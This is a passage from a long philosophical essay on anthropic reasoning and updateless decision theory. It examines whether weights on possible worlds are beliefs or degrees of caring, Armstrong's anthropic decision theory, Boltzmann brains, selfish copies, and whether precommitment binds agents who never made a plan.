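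This argument helps updatelessness against SSA and SIA in cases of duplication, because it removes the support for treating yourself as equally likely to be each observer in a world, which DiGiovanni's derivation of both rules assumes. It doesn't help a defender of UDT dispute the decider's 90% in Psy-Kosh's problem, since there the organizer used a physical process with known chances to select from people who already existed.

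Adlam also rejects the large-world argument for most of science. Theories usually predict how a system will change from one state to another, and observing that change supports the theories that made it likely, however many similar systems exist elsewhere. Adlam allows that predictions about constants or global features of a universe may be exceptions, and the temperature of the background radiation seems to be such a feature. If the large-world argument fails everywhere else, the minimal class becomes easier to defend as a guide to belief.

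Burock (2025) argues in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* that observers aren't essential to the puzzles. Suppose one box holds one marble and another holds a hundred, and somebody shows you a marble. If they first chose a box at random, the marble is equally likely to have come from either. If they drew from all 101 marbles together, the chance that it came from the fuller box is 100/101. Without a description of the procedure, there is no definite answer to which box the marble came from, and the same is true if we replace the marbles with people.

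Burock treats the choice between a small universe and a large one like choosing a box first. Only one universe is real, and you were going to observe yourself in it either way, so your existence doesn't favour the larger. Supporters of SIA deny that you were going to exist either way, so this argument won't persuade them. But Burock's general point supports the decider who updates to 90%, because the problem specifies the organizer's procedure.

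Burock also raises another objection to reference classes. If observers are essentially first-person points of view, nobody can identify other people's and count them. If they are physical systems that anyone can count, then robots with sensors qualify too, and reasoning from being an observer is not special. An updateless agent can accept the second option because it counts decisions and payments, which are events in the world. Ten robots that each lose $1 have lost $10 in total, even if nobody can tell the robots apart.

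Neither critic shows that the updateless agent's own starting point is objective. *Against Many Worlds* (2026) argues that one can't derive self-locating probabilities from the structure of the physical world, and that any extra principle that supplies them is a bare postulate. But it finds similar problems in the choice of ordinary priors. The updateless agent can base its weights for a fair coin on how coins behave. But when it compares two theories of the whole universe, it knows of no similar process that chose between them, and it still needs weights before it can rank plans.

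## Whether a weight on a world is a belief or a degree of caring

Some defenders of updatelessness hold that a weight on a world expresses how much the agent cares about what happens there, and is not a belief. On this view, two people can give a world different weights without disagreeing about any fact.

### Dai's four readings

Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, compares four accounts of what the weights could mean.

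| What is real | What a world's weight measures | Dai's worry |
|---|---|---|
| One possible world | Your confidence that it is the real one | We know nothing about how one world came to be real, and most possible worlds are lifeless |
| All possible worlds | Your confidence that you are in it | Before you observe anything, you have no reason to favour any world, yet the weights can't all be equal |
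| All possible worlds, to different degrees | How real it is | It seems arbitrary which worlds are more real |
| All possible worlds | How much you care about what happens in it | This is arbitrary too, but perhaps people may have arbitrary values |

The weights someone has before observing anything ought to express total ignorance. But any definite set of weights favours some worlds over others. One popular proposal gives a world more weight if a shorter computer program could generate it. The program's length depends on the programming language, and a person who knew nothing would have no grounds for choosing a language.

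Dai considers the reply that evolution has built some starting knowledge into our genes. This only moves the problem back, since evolution would then have been learning from experience and would have needed starting weights too. Dai therefore leans towards reading the weights as degrees of caring, because arbitrary weights are least of a problem on that reading.

A weight can be read as a degree of caring because you value a plan by multiplying each world's weight by the utility of what happens there, and only the product affects your choice. In the ten-person version of Psy-Kosh's problem, someone who gives each world a weight of 1/2 and values every dollar equally says nay. Someone who is 90% confident of tails but cares only a ninth as much about anything that happens there also says nay, because a ninth of 0.9 is 0.1, the same as their credence in heads. These two people would make the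 same choices in every problem about this coin, so their choices can't show which of them is describing the weights correctly.

### Updating as a change in what one cares about

On the caring reading, a person who learns that a coin landed heads and gives tails a weight of zero has stopped caring about the tails world. Updating under SIA means caring more about a world the more people it contains in your position. A decider who updates to 90% on tails and says yea treats a dollar for the charity as nine times as important on tails as on heads, although the children need it equally in both worlds.

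That description makes updating look like a moral mistake, but it can persuade only people who already accept the caring reading. A decider who thinks tails is simply more likely will reject it.

Benja asked what values a person would need for updating to be the right policy by updateless standards. They would have to be indifferent to every world in which they don't exist as a conscious observer facing the decision. Such a person ranks plans by

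Σ P(*w*) × *m*(*w*, π) × U(*o*(*w*, π))

where P(*w*) is the original weight of world *w* and U(*o*(*w*, π)) is the utility of following plan π there. The new term *m*(*w*, π) is 1 if you face the decision in that world and 0 if you don't. A Bayesian also divides the result by the total probability of facing the decision. If that total is the same for every plan, the division doesn't affect the ranking, so the indifferent person and the Bayesian choose alike.

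Benja's objection to both of them is a case in which your choice affects where you face the decision. Omega, the honest and very accurate predictor, wakes you in the year 2100 and hands you a box with a button. Pressing it does nothing except harm you. In the original, Omega tortures you, but Benja later agreed that losing $1 would have made the point just as well. Omega gives you the box in only two circumstances. Either humanity has flourished and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't.

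Suppose that both fates had an even chance, that Omega is right 99% of the time, and that humanity's survival is worth 1,000,000 to you. Pressing costs you 1. Your choice has no effect on humanity's fate, so by the original weights the plan to press is worth 499,999.5 and the plan to refrain is worth 500,000. Someone who ignores the worlds where they don't have the box calculates instead

press: 1/2 × (0.99 × 999,999 − 0.01 × 1) = 494,999.5

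refrain: 1/2 × (0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1,000,000) = 5,000

and presses. The button seems to them to save humanity, but all they achieve by pressing is to hold the box in the worlds where humanity was safe anyway.

Benja concedes that somebody could have such values, and should then press. But this person would not care at all about a version of themselves who was exactly the same until five seconds ago, when Omega didn't hand over the box. The indifference also has a flaw if it is only a way of describing updating. The zero point of a utility scale, like that of a temperature scale, is normally arbitrary. But if Omega creates people only if it predicts that they will press a certain button, an indifferent person presses if their world's utility is above zero and refuses if it is below. The choice then depends on the zero point, and nothing in ordinary updating determines where that should be.

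Dai raised an intermediate possibility, that you care about worlds you aren't in, but less than about your own. Suppose Omega asks for $100 on heads and would have given you only $101 on tails. A fully updateless agent gains an average of 50 cents by paying, but someone who values money in the other world even 1% less than money in this one refuses. With the usual prize of $10,000, they would have to value it more than 99% less before they refused. Benja's argument against complete indifference doesn't rule out these milder preferences.

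### How values set the odds

Suppose a machine creates one copy of you if a fair coin lands heads and ten if it lands tails. Each copy can take a bet that wins it $1 on tails and loses it some amount *x* on heads. The copies can't tell themselves apart, so they all choose alike. If they care about their total winnings, accepting is worth

1/2 × 10 × $1 − 1/2 × *x*

and they should risk up to $10. Now suppose there is only one shared payoff, so that on tails the whole group receives $1. Accepting is then worth 1/2 × $1 − 1/2 × *x*, and they should risk no more than $1.

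Each world has a weight of 1/2 whether or not the copies share the payoff, and the odds a copy accepts change only because the payoffs do. An onlooker who saw one copy accept a loss of up to $10 to win $1 might nevertheless infer that its credence in tails was 10/11, as SIA implies. If the payoff were shared, the onlooker would infer 1/2, as SSA implies.

Anthropic decision theory, Armstrong's version of UDT, applies this to people's values. An agent who follows it adopts any self-confirming link with others who would do the same, then maximizes expected utility given that link, using the coin's ordinary probabilities. Armstrong illustrates the theory with a Sleeping Beauty who can buy a coupon each time she wakes. Each coupon pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and Armstrong asks what is the highest price *x* she should pay for it.

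If she adds up the gains of all her wakings, buying is worth 1/2 × 2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1 − 3*x*/2, so she should pay up to £2/3, or about 67p. If she averages over the wakings, treating them as different people, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − *x*) − 1/2 × *x* = 1/2 − *x*, and she should pay up to 50p. The total gives a thirder's odds and the average a halfer's. (A thorough altruist would also care about whoever sells the coupons, so Armstrong supposes that an unconscious machine sells them.)

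A selfish agent can arrive at either price, depending on what she identifies with. Suppose the machine can create two copies, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. On heads it creates one of them, with equal chances, and on tails it creates both. If Sleeping Beauty identifies with her own body, she doesn't care what happens on heads when only Snow White exists. If she identifies with whoever has her psychology, she cares about whichever copy exists on heads, but still puts herself first on tails.

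| What Beauty cares about | Value of buying at £*x* | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| A cause that the money serves, or everyone's total welfare | 1 − 3*x*/2 | 67p |
| The average welfare of the copies | 1/2 − *x* | 50p |
| Herself, identified by her body | 1/2 − 3*x*/4 | 67p |
| Herself, identified by her psychology | 1/2 − *x* | 50p |

Armstrong derives these prices by assuming that an agent can commit its future copies to a choice, provided they remember the commitment and have the same preferences. He also assumes that people who face the same choices, probabilities and outcomes should decide alike, however their situations came about. This second assumption extends the result to copies who had no predecessor to commit them. The selfish cases need a further assumption, that only the utilities of the possible linked decisions matter. A follower of CDT could reject this last assumption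 because it allows each copy to take the others' matching choices into account.

The theory also gives the reference class a new role. Suppose Beauty averages over the copies and Ω other individuals who have no part in the experiment. Buying then raises the average on tails by 2(1 − *x*)/(2 + Ω) and lowers it on heads by *x*/(1 + Ω). These balance at

*x* = 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω)

which is 50p if there are no others, 57p if there is one, 65p if there are ten and almost 67p if there are a million. It is also exactly the credence in tails that SSA gives if the same Ω individuals are in the reference class. The million chimpanzees in Carlsmith's example therefore affect Beauty's price if she averages over chimpanzees as well as people. Armstrong regards this as a familiar difficulty with average utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize average welfare, because one's choices then depend on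 whose welfare goes into the average.

That is some progress, since people have reasons independent of anthropics for including chimpanzees in their moral concern or leaving them out. But few people would accept a different price for a coupon because of animals it can't affect, so the analogy may count against average utilitarianism as much as it helps explain SSA.

### The Presumptuous Philosopher

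Bostrom devised the Presumptuous Philosopher as an objection to SIA. Physicists have narrowed the field to two theories, which they consider equally plausible. On the smaller theory, the universe contains a trillion trillion observers, and on the larger it contains a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to do a simple experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because SIA favours worlds with more observers and so already makes the larger theory a trillion times as likely.

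Dai turned this into a decision. The experiment costs $1. If the physicists skip it and wrongly assume the larger theory, a power plant designed on that theory will explode and kill someone. An updateless agent gives each theory a weight of 1/2, but about a trillion times as many groups of physicists make the same choice if the larger theory is true. Skipping the experiment therefore saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills.

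Whether to skip the experiment depends on whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death. Dai compares this to Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured or for a vast number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. If you add up the benefits and value a life at less than a trillion dollars, you should skip the experiment. If you average over the people affected, you compare one person's dollar with one person's life, and you should do it.

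Dai concluded that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones, and saw several possible responses. Someone confident that the philosopher is wrong, but unsure about ethics, could adjust their morality until it requires the experiment. Someone with firm moral views could let them determine how to reason about the universe. Or one could take the connection as a sign that something has gone wrong, because questions of fact shouldn't depend so closely on morality.

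Dai wavered between the first two approaches. One of Dai's suggestions was to give individuals less weight the more complex the description needed to pick them out. Picking one person out of a trillion takes about 40 binary digits, so if each additional digit halves a person's weight, the larger universe loses its whole advantage.

Armstrong reaches a similar split by way of the philosopher's motives. A selfish philosopher bets at even odds, because the winnings of a trillion others are of no interest to him. A philosopher who wants the greatest total welfare bets at a trillion to one, because on the larger theory a trillion philosophers win the bet together. (This requires the larger universe to contain more philosophers as well as more people. If each universe contained only one philosopher, even SIA would leave the odds at 1:1. The philosopher would be a trillion times as likely to exist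 in the larger universe, but only a trillionth as likely to be the one philosopher there.)

Armstrong thinks the altruist's bet is no stranger than any other bet on a small chance of an enormous benefit. But some of the presumption remains. Suppose the physicists do the experiment, which is wrong one time in a million, and the result favours the smaller theory. On the larger theory, a million groups would have got this result by mistake for each group that gets it correctly on the smaller theory. The altruist therefore still bets on the larger theory at a million to one. He acts against the evidence just as the original philosopher would have, though without claiming to know which theory is true.

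### Where the preferences come from

A LessWrong reader complained that Dai had devised UDT to understand anthropic reasoning, but that it mostly hid the problem. The reader thought that some anthropic questions must have definite answers, because someone who goes through many copying experiments will remember seeing each outcome with a certain frequency, and a good theory should predict that frequency.

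Dai replied with an example in which the remembered frequency is a bad guide. In each round, an experimenter makes two copies of a person, making three people with the hidden labels A, B and C. Each guesses whether their label is A. The experimenter then reveals the labels, makes another copy of each person, and gives that copy a cake if the guess was right. At the end of the round, the experimenter deletes everyone except the original A. The survivor remembers being A every time. Yet it is better for all three to guess "not A", because two copies then get a cake per round instead of one.

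The reader objected that deleting people to change the frequencies was cheating. Among all the people who learn their labels, one in three learns that their label is A, which matches the best guess. But this answer depends on counting everyone equally, including the people who won't survive, so one has to decide whom to count before there is a frequency to predict.

Dai has since become less sure that converting anthropic questions into ethical ones solves anything. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai writes that treating different approaches to anthropics as different preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", and asks where those preferences are supposed to come from.

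The caring reading also seems to permit wishful thinking. One of Dai's readers asked why, if no fact makes one set of weights correct, a person shouldn't care only about worlds where everything turns out well for them. The difference between a creationist and an atheist would then be a matter of taste. Dai answered that the initial weights are a matter for moral philosophy, but that people can't choose them at will, any more than they can make themselves happy by giving every outcome infinite utility. A contributor to the discussion of *A relatively brief explanation of Boltzmann brains* similarly holds that someone who cares mostly about worlds where they win the lottery has a very silly moral belief but hasn't made a mistake about the facts.

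As a test, Dai asked what the reader would do after seeing a watertight proof that all possible worlds are real. Dai argued that if the reader wouldn't start spending everything on lottery tickets, they already cared more about simple, orderly worlds than about the worlds where they win. The reader thought this a good point but had another explanation. Wishing had never worked for them, and their memories suggested that their experiences would keep following simple laws. That sounds like a belief about which world is real. Both explanations fit the decision not to buy tickets, so the test shows only that the caring reading is compatible with sensible behaviour.

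*What does probability really mean*, a 2022 LessWrong post, asked whether the site had reached a consensus on Dai's question. Its author had the impression that many people preferred the caring reading, though the author had reservations about it.

### Boltzmann brains

Yudkowsky had worried that without anthropic reasoning he couldn't deny being a Boltzmann brain, a short-lived brain that forms by chance with false memories. Some cosmological models predict that the universe will settle at a fixed temperature slightly above absolute zero. Random fluctuations would then keep producing such brains, some with exactly your present experiences, until they outnumbered ordinary people.

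In *Forcing Anthropics* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines that a digit of pi determines whether a billion copies of you wake in green rooms and one in a red room, or the reverse. You wake in a red room. He asks anyone who refuses to update, and so stays at 50%, why they don't believe they are a Boltzmann brain. One reader thought the question should instead be put to people who do update, because the main reason to think you are a Boltzmann brain is that there are so many of them, and this matters only if you reason from the number of observers in your position. The reader added that anyone who takes the hypothesis seriously can't trust their memories, and so can't estimate any probabilities.

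An updateless agent doesn't have to decide whether it is a Boltzmann brain. It adds up the effects of a plan on everyone who follows it, and a brain that dissolves within a second can't carry out a plan. Even a billion such brains for every ordinary person would not change how one plan compares with another. *The (Boltzmann) Brain-In-A-Jar* states the underlying rule that, when choosing, you can ignore any possible state of the universe in which your actions make no difference to your utility.

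This is a sound rule for choosing, as Christiano suggested about worlds where one's decision has no effects, but it applies to fewer cases than one might hope. A LessWrong reader imagined choosing between an hour of lifting weights, which has benefits later, and an hour of eating chocolate. Suppose the exercise is worth 10 to an ordinary person and the chocolate is worth 1 to anyone who eats it. If there are a billion brains that last for exactly this hour for every ordinary person, and you care equally about them all, the chocolate is worth about a billion in total and the exercise only 10. Someone who replied still wanted to exercise because they cared much more about the ordinary versions of themselves, but didn't know how to justify this mathematically.

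Values and decision theory both affect the answer. Armstrong's *Boltzmann brain decision theory* explains that a follower of CDT needs to consider only the brains that are exact copies of them, since these are the only ones they might be. Functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT, also counts brains whose actions match one's own for other reasons. Armstrong finds that if its follower wants to maximize total happiness, the happiness of these brains can dominate the decision. Lack of influence is therefore a good reason to ignore the briefest brains, but ignoring the others requires caring less about them.

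The rule also doesn't settle what to believe. Another reader pointed out that it might still be correct to expect to dissolve, even if expecting it was useless. A defender of the rule agreed, but added that this expectation was useless only in the case of Boltzmann brains. In most anthropic problems, each person's choice does have effects, so one can't avoid the problem this way.

### Copies that each favour themselves

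UDT ranks whole outcomes by a single set of preferences, so it doesn't suit people who care most about themselves. In *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011), Dai asks how to design a selfish agent and finds a drawback in each of three designs.

One design values only what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. A second has a fixed description of one individual built into its values, and cares about whoever fits it. A third starts by caring about everyone and, with each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing. The second can follow UDT, but humans aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. The first and third refuse to pay in the counterfactual mugging, and would want to rewrite themselves if they could.

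An example shows why they would want to. You care only about your own pleasure, and somebody is about to copy you. Afterwards, one copy will choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other copy. Beforehand, you would like it to choose the 2 units, since you have no reason to favour either copy. But the choosing copy will also care only about its own pleasure, so it will take the 1 unit, and no plan will suit both copies and the original.

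One of Dai's readers suggested that a person could have a pointer to themselves instead of a description, like an instruction to open whatever file is at a certain place on this computer. This explains how humans could be selfish without being born with a description of themselves, but it doesn't remove the conflict, because the same instruction opens a different file if you move it to another computer. Armstrong makes the same point with two nationalists from different countries who both say "my country right or wrong" but have opposite preferences.

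A selfish machine could prevent further conflict by freezing its values. Dai suggests that a human might instead see the narrowing of concern as a mistake and rewind it. Someone who rewinds to before their first observation is no longer selfish. Dai doesn't know whether people should freeze their values, rewind them, or keep a decision theory that leads to such conflicts rather than adopt an alien one.

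This is why selfishness made Dai doubt UDT's answer to the counterfactual mugging. Wanting to keep the $100 resembles a copy wanting to keep its 1 unit of pleasure, because in both cases someone cares most about the person they have turned out to be. If that concern is legitimate, UDT may be wrong to recommend paying, since it can't represent the concern.

A reader of Dai's later post thought the difficulty less serious and compared it to impatience. People sometimes prefer a small reward now to a larger one tomorrow, while wishing that their future selves would be more patient. The reader argued that a rational agent should settle such disagreements by negotiation among its selves. Selfish copies could likewise agree to care about one another. That works well if they agree before the copying, but afterwards the copy that can take 1 unit for itself has nothing to gain from an agreement.

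### Matolcsi's chocolate bet

Matolcsi (2026, *Probabilities are not the right concept*) accepts much of the case against anthropic probabilities but is not satisfied with calling all probabilities subjective. If a friend says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is in the next room, the friend seems to be wrong, rather than just to have unusual tastes. A rule that favours simple worlds can't show this by itself, because someone could invent a programming language in which "Bigfoot is next door" takes very little code to express.

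Matolcsi therefore tries to define a probability as the odds at which a person is indifferent between the two sides of a bet. In his account, even anticipating an event means betting your time on thinking about its consequences, and being surprised means losing such a bet.

If Sleeping Beauty bets money at each waking and cares about her total, she breaks even at odds that imply a probability of 1/3 for heads. But money is an awkward measure of belief because its value can depend on the event being bet on. Ten dollars would be worth very little after hyperinflation, so we can't infer much about how likely someone thinks hyperinflation is from a bet that pays ten dollars if it happens.

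Matolcsi replaces the money with chocolate. At each waking, Beauty can choose to receive a piece if the coin landed heads, or a piece if a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh each time, is below *p*. Her probability of heads is the *p* at which she doesn't mind which she chooses. She will forget the first waking, so she has to decide what a second, identical piece of chocolate adds. Suppose it adds a fraction *v* of the value of the first. Betting on heads is worth 1/2. Betting on the random number is worth *p* if the coin landed heads and 2*p* − (1 − *v*)*p*² if it landed tails. She is indifferent when

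3*p* − (1 − *v*)*p*² = 1

If the second piece is as good as the first, *v* is 1 and *p* is 1/3. If the second piece adds nothing, *v* is 0 and *p* is about 0.382. If it adds half as much, *p* is about 0.354. Beauty's "probability" of heads therefore lies between 0.333 and 0.382, depending on the value of repeated experiences, which has nothing to do with the coin.

Even the top of this range is well below a halfer's 1/2, because the experimenter uses a separate random number for each waking, which gives Beauty two chances of getting at least one piece on tails. If the experimenter used the same number for both wakings, and a second piece added nothing, she would be indifferent at exactly 1/2. So her odds depend on the details of the bet as well as on her values.

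To avoid such complications, Matolcsi considers bets whose prize is a happy planet that appears far away and has no connection with Earth. With these bets, Beauty again arrives at 1/3. But the method fails for questions like "Am I in a simulation?", because it isn't clear whether the planet should appear inside or outside the simulation. Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for everyday matters such as rain, but that in anthropics one should ask which bet or action is being considered. He therefore doesn't choose between SIA and SSA, though he thinks SIA is usually closer to correct.

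### Caring about more than simple worlds

The last post in the series, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, proposes a theory that Matolcsi calls Optimization with Subjective Allocation of Care. Taking an umbrella helps the versions of you who will encounter rain and slightly inconveniences the others. Matolcsi thinks that no physical quantity makes some of these versions more real than others, so choosing which to favour is a value judgement.

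A person following this theory divides their concern among several ways of weighting worlds and moments, and the value they can get from each is capped. Someone who puts 2% of their concern into filling all of space with joy can gain at most that 2%. The limit stays the same even if they learn there are a hundred times as many stars as they thought. A philosopher with capped concerns wouldn't treat a universe as a trillion times as important merely because it held a trillion times as many people.

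Matolcsi distributes only about 0.1% of his concern among worlds in proportion to their mathematical simplicity. The rest goes to worlds that are, for example, especially dramatic or beautiful. He argues that observation still guides his choices by showing where he has influence, so this weighting need not lead back to wishful thinking. Objects around him fall at the same rate and no dragons defy gravity, so he evidently cannot do much for the most dramatic worlds directly.

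Matolcsi might still affect such worlds indirectly, for instance if a god in one of them had created this orderly world as a test. He gives such stories a weight of 0.1% and then divides by four, because they are contrived. The other worlds therefore contribute about 99.9% × 0.1% × 1/4 = 0.025% of his total concern, against 0.1% for the simple worlds, which makes them a fifth of the influence he has left. He lowers this share to 1% after considering how special the present time seems to be and how little anyone knows about what would help the other worlds. He thinks he should perhaps call his grandparents a little more often, but in practice he acts almost as if the world were what it seems.

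Matolcsi admits the numbers are more or less invented. The calculation also seems to rely on ordinary belief. Whether an orderly world is a good place from which to influence a dramatic one doesn't depend on what he values, and his discount for contrived stories resembles the preference for simple explanations that degrees of caring were supposed to replace.

### Belief without caring

DiGiovanni rejects the caring reading. In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, he accepts the first account in Dai's table, on which one world is real and probabilities express beliefs about which one it is. He agrees that it is mysterious why the world is as it is, but doesn't think our puzzlement is a reason to suppose that other worlds exist. He also doesn't mind if the starting weights are partly arbitrary. He says that when he forms a belief, he doesn't seem to be answering the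 question of how much he cares about different possible worlds.

Introspection doesn't settle the question, because a person could care more about some worlds than others without experiencing it as caring. One of Dai's readers suggested that this might be how caring about simple worlds feels from the inside. But DiGiovanni's reply weakens Dai's main argument. The arbitrariness of starting weights favours reading them as degrees of caring only if beliefs must not be arbitrary. Someone who thinks reasonable people can start from different beliefs doesn't need to treat the weights as values.

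Logical coins raise a further difficulty for the caring reading. In Psy-Kosh's marble version, the bucket depends on a digit of pi that nobody has worked out, and everyone gives each value a weight of 1/2. One of Dai's readers objected that many things seem possible only because we can't see all the consequences of what we know. The digit has the same value in every possible world, so on the caring reading half of each person's concern would be for a world that couldn't exist. Defenders of UDT can reply that people have to plan for situations they can't yet rule out, including impossible ones. That is a good reason to keep the weight at 1/2, but the weight then reflects uncertainty about the digit rather than equal concern for two worlds.

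## Whether the best plan binds someone who never made it

A decider needs a reason to keep using the original weights on worlds after the organizer has spoken, whether those weights are beliefs or degrees of caring. Defenders of updatelessness often appeal to consistency over time. An agent that updates can foresee that its later self will depart from the plan it now prefers. Updating is therefore unstable, because such an agent would make itself stop updating if it could rewrite its own decision rule.

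We can measure this motive in dollars in the ten-person version of Psy-Kosh's problem. Suppose the ten people know before the toss that any decider will update, treat the other deciders' answers as linked to their own, and say yea. The charity can then expect $550, compared with $700 if all the deciders say nay. The ten should therefore be willing to give up as much as $150 of the donation for a pill that stops them from updating on the news that they are deciders.

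*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2009) calls a decision rule self-recommending if it ranks among the best rules to adopt by its own standard. A rule can fail this test without being defective. For example, someone who has seen a coin land heads, but knows they will forget this before they can bet, may prefer the rule "always bet on heads" to their usual one because of their poor memory. Meacham makes similar allowances for people who expect their values to change or who expect to break the rule. Memory loss might also excuse a failure in Sleeping Beauty's case, because she forgets her Monday waking. The ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem remember everything and want the same thing throughout, so their case is a better test of the argument.

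Before the toss, the argument gives the ten people a good reason to bind whoever ends up deciding. But someone who made no commitment and learns of the problem only after the organizer has picked them needs a further reason to act as if they had made one.

The argument also doesn't lead every agent all the way to UDT. In one of Meacham's examples, a predictor fills the boxes in Newcomb's problem before the player is born. A follower of CDT who can bind themselves perfectly will still take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change the prediction.

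### Beauty with and without a commitment

DiGiovanni's *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* applies this distinction to Briggs's Dutch book, in which a Beauty who follows EDT and SIA loses about $5 however the coin lands. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet and can see that taking both bets is certain to lose money. So she commits to taking only the first, and the bookie can't exploit her.

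In the other case, Beauty wakes without having committed to anything. She now thinks tails likely enough to make the second bet favourable, and that bet's payoff is the same whether or not she took the first. The two bets together guarantee a loss, but she is now choosing only whether to take the second. DiGiovanni concludes that the sure loss doesn't show that taking it is a mistake.

DiGiovanni argues that Beauty can endorse updating and still commit to act as though she had never updated, because EDT ranks only the available actions and a commitment removes some of them. She can consistently update, keep the commitment, and act on her updated credence whenever no commitment applies.

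This reply relies on a view that the philosopher Brian Hedden calls time-slice rationality. DiGiovanni's *Against dynamic consistency* explains it by treating you today and you tomorrow as two decision-makers who share most of their values but have different evidence. Two people can each choose sensibly and still produce a result that both dislike. If the same is true of one person at two times, a loss that builds up over several days doesn't prove that the person chose badly on any of those days.

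Meacham examines a related defence, which he calls the Binding Principle. Under this principle, if a decision theory has bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against the theory. In one example, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, but she loses 10 if she takes infinitely many pieces. Each piece is worth taking whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could bind herself to stop after a hundred pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and avoid the loss of 10.

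Meacham rejects the principle and compares it to a move in another puzzle. A man can flee to either of two cities, but Death has almost certainly predicted which one he will choose and will be waiting there. If the man could choose by tossing a coin that Death can't predict, his chance of survival would rise to 50%, but he would then face a different problem. Similarly, knowing what Eve would do if she could bind herself doesn't tell her what to do when she can't. Meacham's objection is fair against anyone who points only to the Beauty who commits. To defend the Beauty who doesn't, DiGiovanni needs the stronger claim that her Sunday self's point of view has no authority over her.

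### The deciders with and without a meeting

Suppose the ten people meet before the toss. They agree to say nay, because its expected value is $700 and that of yea is $550. One of them then learns that they are a decider and becomes 90% confident of tails. If the decider expects the others to keep the agreement whatever happens, they will keep it too, since a lone yea has an expected value of only $10. But if the decider follows EDT and treats the answers as linked, breaking the agreement seems to mean that everyone breaks it, so yea looks better, with an expected value of $910 rather than $700.

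The group can prevent this with a deposit, so that the charity loses $26 for each decider who says yea. If their answers are linked, an updating decider expects a joint yea to cost the charity 0.9 × 9 × $26 + 0.1 × $26 = $213.20 in deposits. That is slightly more than the $210 by which yea seemed better, so the deciders say nay. No deposit is forfeited, and the charity gets its full $700.

Without a deposit, the group has to rely on the agreement itself. DiGiovanni warns that intending to do something doesn't bind your later self to do it. Intentions often seem to work because other motives help. If you have talked yourself into going to the gym, turning back feels like a waste, and if you have promised to keep a friend's secret, your conscience makes you want to keep it. But in the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, he can't imagine feeling worse for taking both boxes.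 An agreement among ten people who want to help a charity seems closer to the promise about the secret, so it may well hold.

If a decider would have welcomed a deposit, why can't they skip it and just say nay? Carlsmith asks a similar question about Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller dying in the desert whom a driver will rescue only if he expects to be paid once they reach the city. The traveller would gladly set up a bomb that will blow off their own arm if they don't pay, so why not skip the bomb and pay? DiGiovanni answers with a case in which your mother finds you safe in the city, and the driver, who is frail and harmless, demands that she burn $5. She cares about your survival as much as you do, but burning the money can no longer contribute to it. Likewise, a deposit changes what saying yea will do, but the thought that a deposit would have been useful doesn't.

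Now suppose there was no meeting. On DiGiovanni's view, a decider who follows EDT, treats the answers as linked and has made no commitment should say yea. The right answer then depends on small details of timing. Suppose the organizer reads two statements to each decider, one explaining the rules and the other telling them that they are a decider. If the rules come first, people who can bind themselves should commit to nay before they hear the second statement. If the announcement comes first, they have no chance to do this, and they should say yea. They end up with the same information either way, but the charity gets $700 if the rules come first and an average of $550 if the announcement does.

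DiGiovanni can reply that people in the first case had an option that people in the second lacked, and that what one should do depends on one's options. This reply is consistent, but it makes the order of two statements matter more than one might expect. The practical harm is limited if the game continues, because everybody can commit to nay for the remaining rounds after the first.

### When nobody was there to make a plan

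In some anthropic problems, the participants could not have met beforehand. If a machine creates one person on heads and ten on tails, none of them existed before the toss. DiGiovanni agrees that it can be sensible to convince yourself beforehand that updatelessness is rational, since this may help you keep to a good plan. But he objects to using the same argument to settle what newly created observers should believe, because those observers had no earlier selves who wanted to bind them.

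In 2010 Benja accepted a limit of this kind. Suppose Omega explains that it tossed the coin for a counterfactual mugging a million years ago, and would have turned the sky green if the coin had landed the other way. Everyone has always seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a reason to turn themselves into someone who would pay. Benja concluded that one shouldn't pay in this case.

Benja later came to think that one should, because of the l-zombie argument. If the sky had turned green, the people who grew up under a blue sky would never have existed, but Omega would still have acted on its prediction of what they would do. This argument doesn't involve any earlier self, so it isn't an extension of the argument from self-modification. It depends on the separate premise that a world you know isn't real can still give you reasons to act. DiGiovanni denies this premise because he thinks the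 world where the coin landed otherwise "simply doesn't exist".

### The prior you held at fifteen

In the discussion of *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, Dai also raised the difficulty of which prior an updateless agent should use. An agent may want to bind its later selves without choosing a plan for them, because they will have more computing power to find a good one. It can make them updateless and leave the details to them, so Dai expected hardly any later agents to update.

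DiGiovanni agreed that agents should modify themselves in this way, but thought they should commit to the prior they have when they make the change. That prior can already reflect everything they learned before then.

Dai then asked what happens to someone who isn't yet sure about updatelessness. They might resolve that, if they are ever persuaded, they will go back to today's prior instead of using the one they have by then. But once persuaded, they could also reason that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen if they had known about the subject, and that their failure to do so was an accident they can now correct. They would then need a reason to honour the resolution they made today but not the one they would have made at fifteen.

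For example, suppose at fifteen you gave even odds to Canberra and Sydney being the capital of Australia, and you have since learned that it is Canberra. Omega now asks you for $100. It explains that, had the capital been Sydney, it would have given you $10,000 if it predicted you would pay in your present situation. Paying loses $100 by today's prior, but a plan to pay is worth 1/2 × $10,000 − 1/2 × $100 = $4,950 by the prior you held at fifteen.

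DiGiovanni gave two answers. He doubted that a delayed resolution would achieve its purpose even for today's prior. Your evidence is now like that of agents you might hope to keep cooperating with, but by the time you act it will differ from theirs, and your decisions will be less closely linked. He also denied that there was a mistake to correct. An earlier self choosing among plans might have called his choice a mistake, but he no longer has that self's point of view. To convince him, one would have to show that his anthropic evidence isn't evidence.

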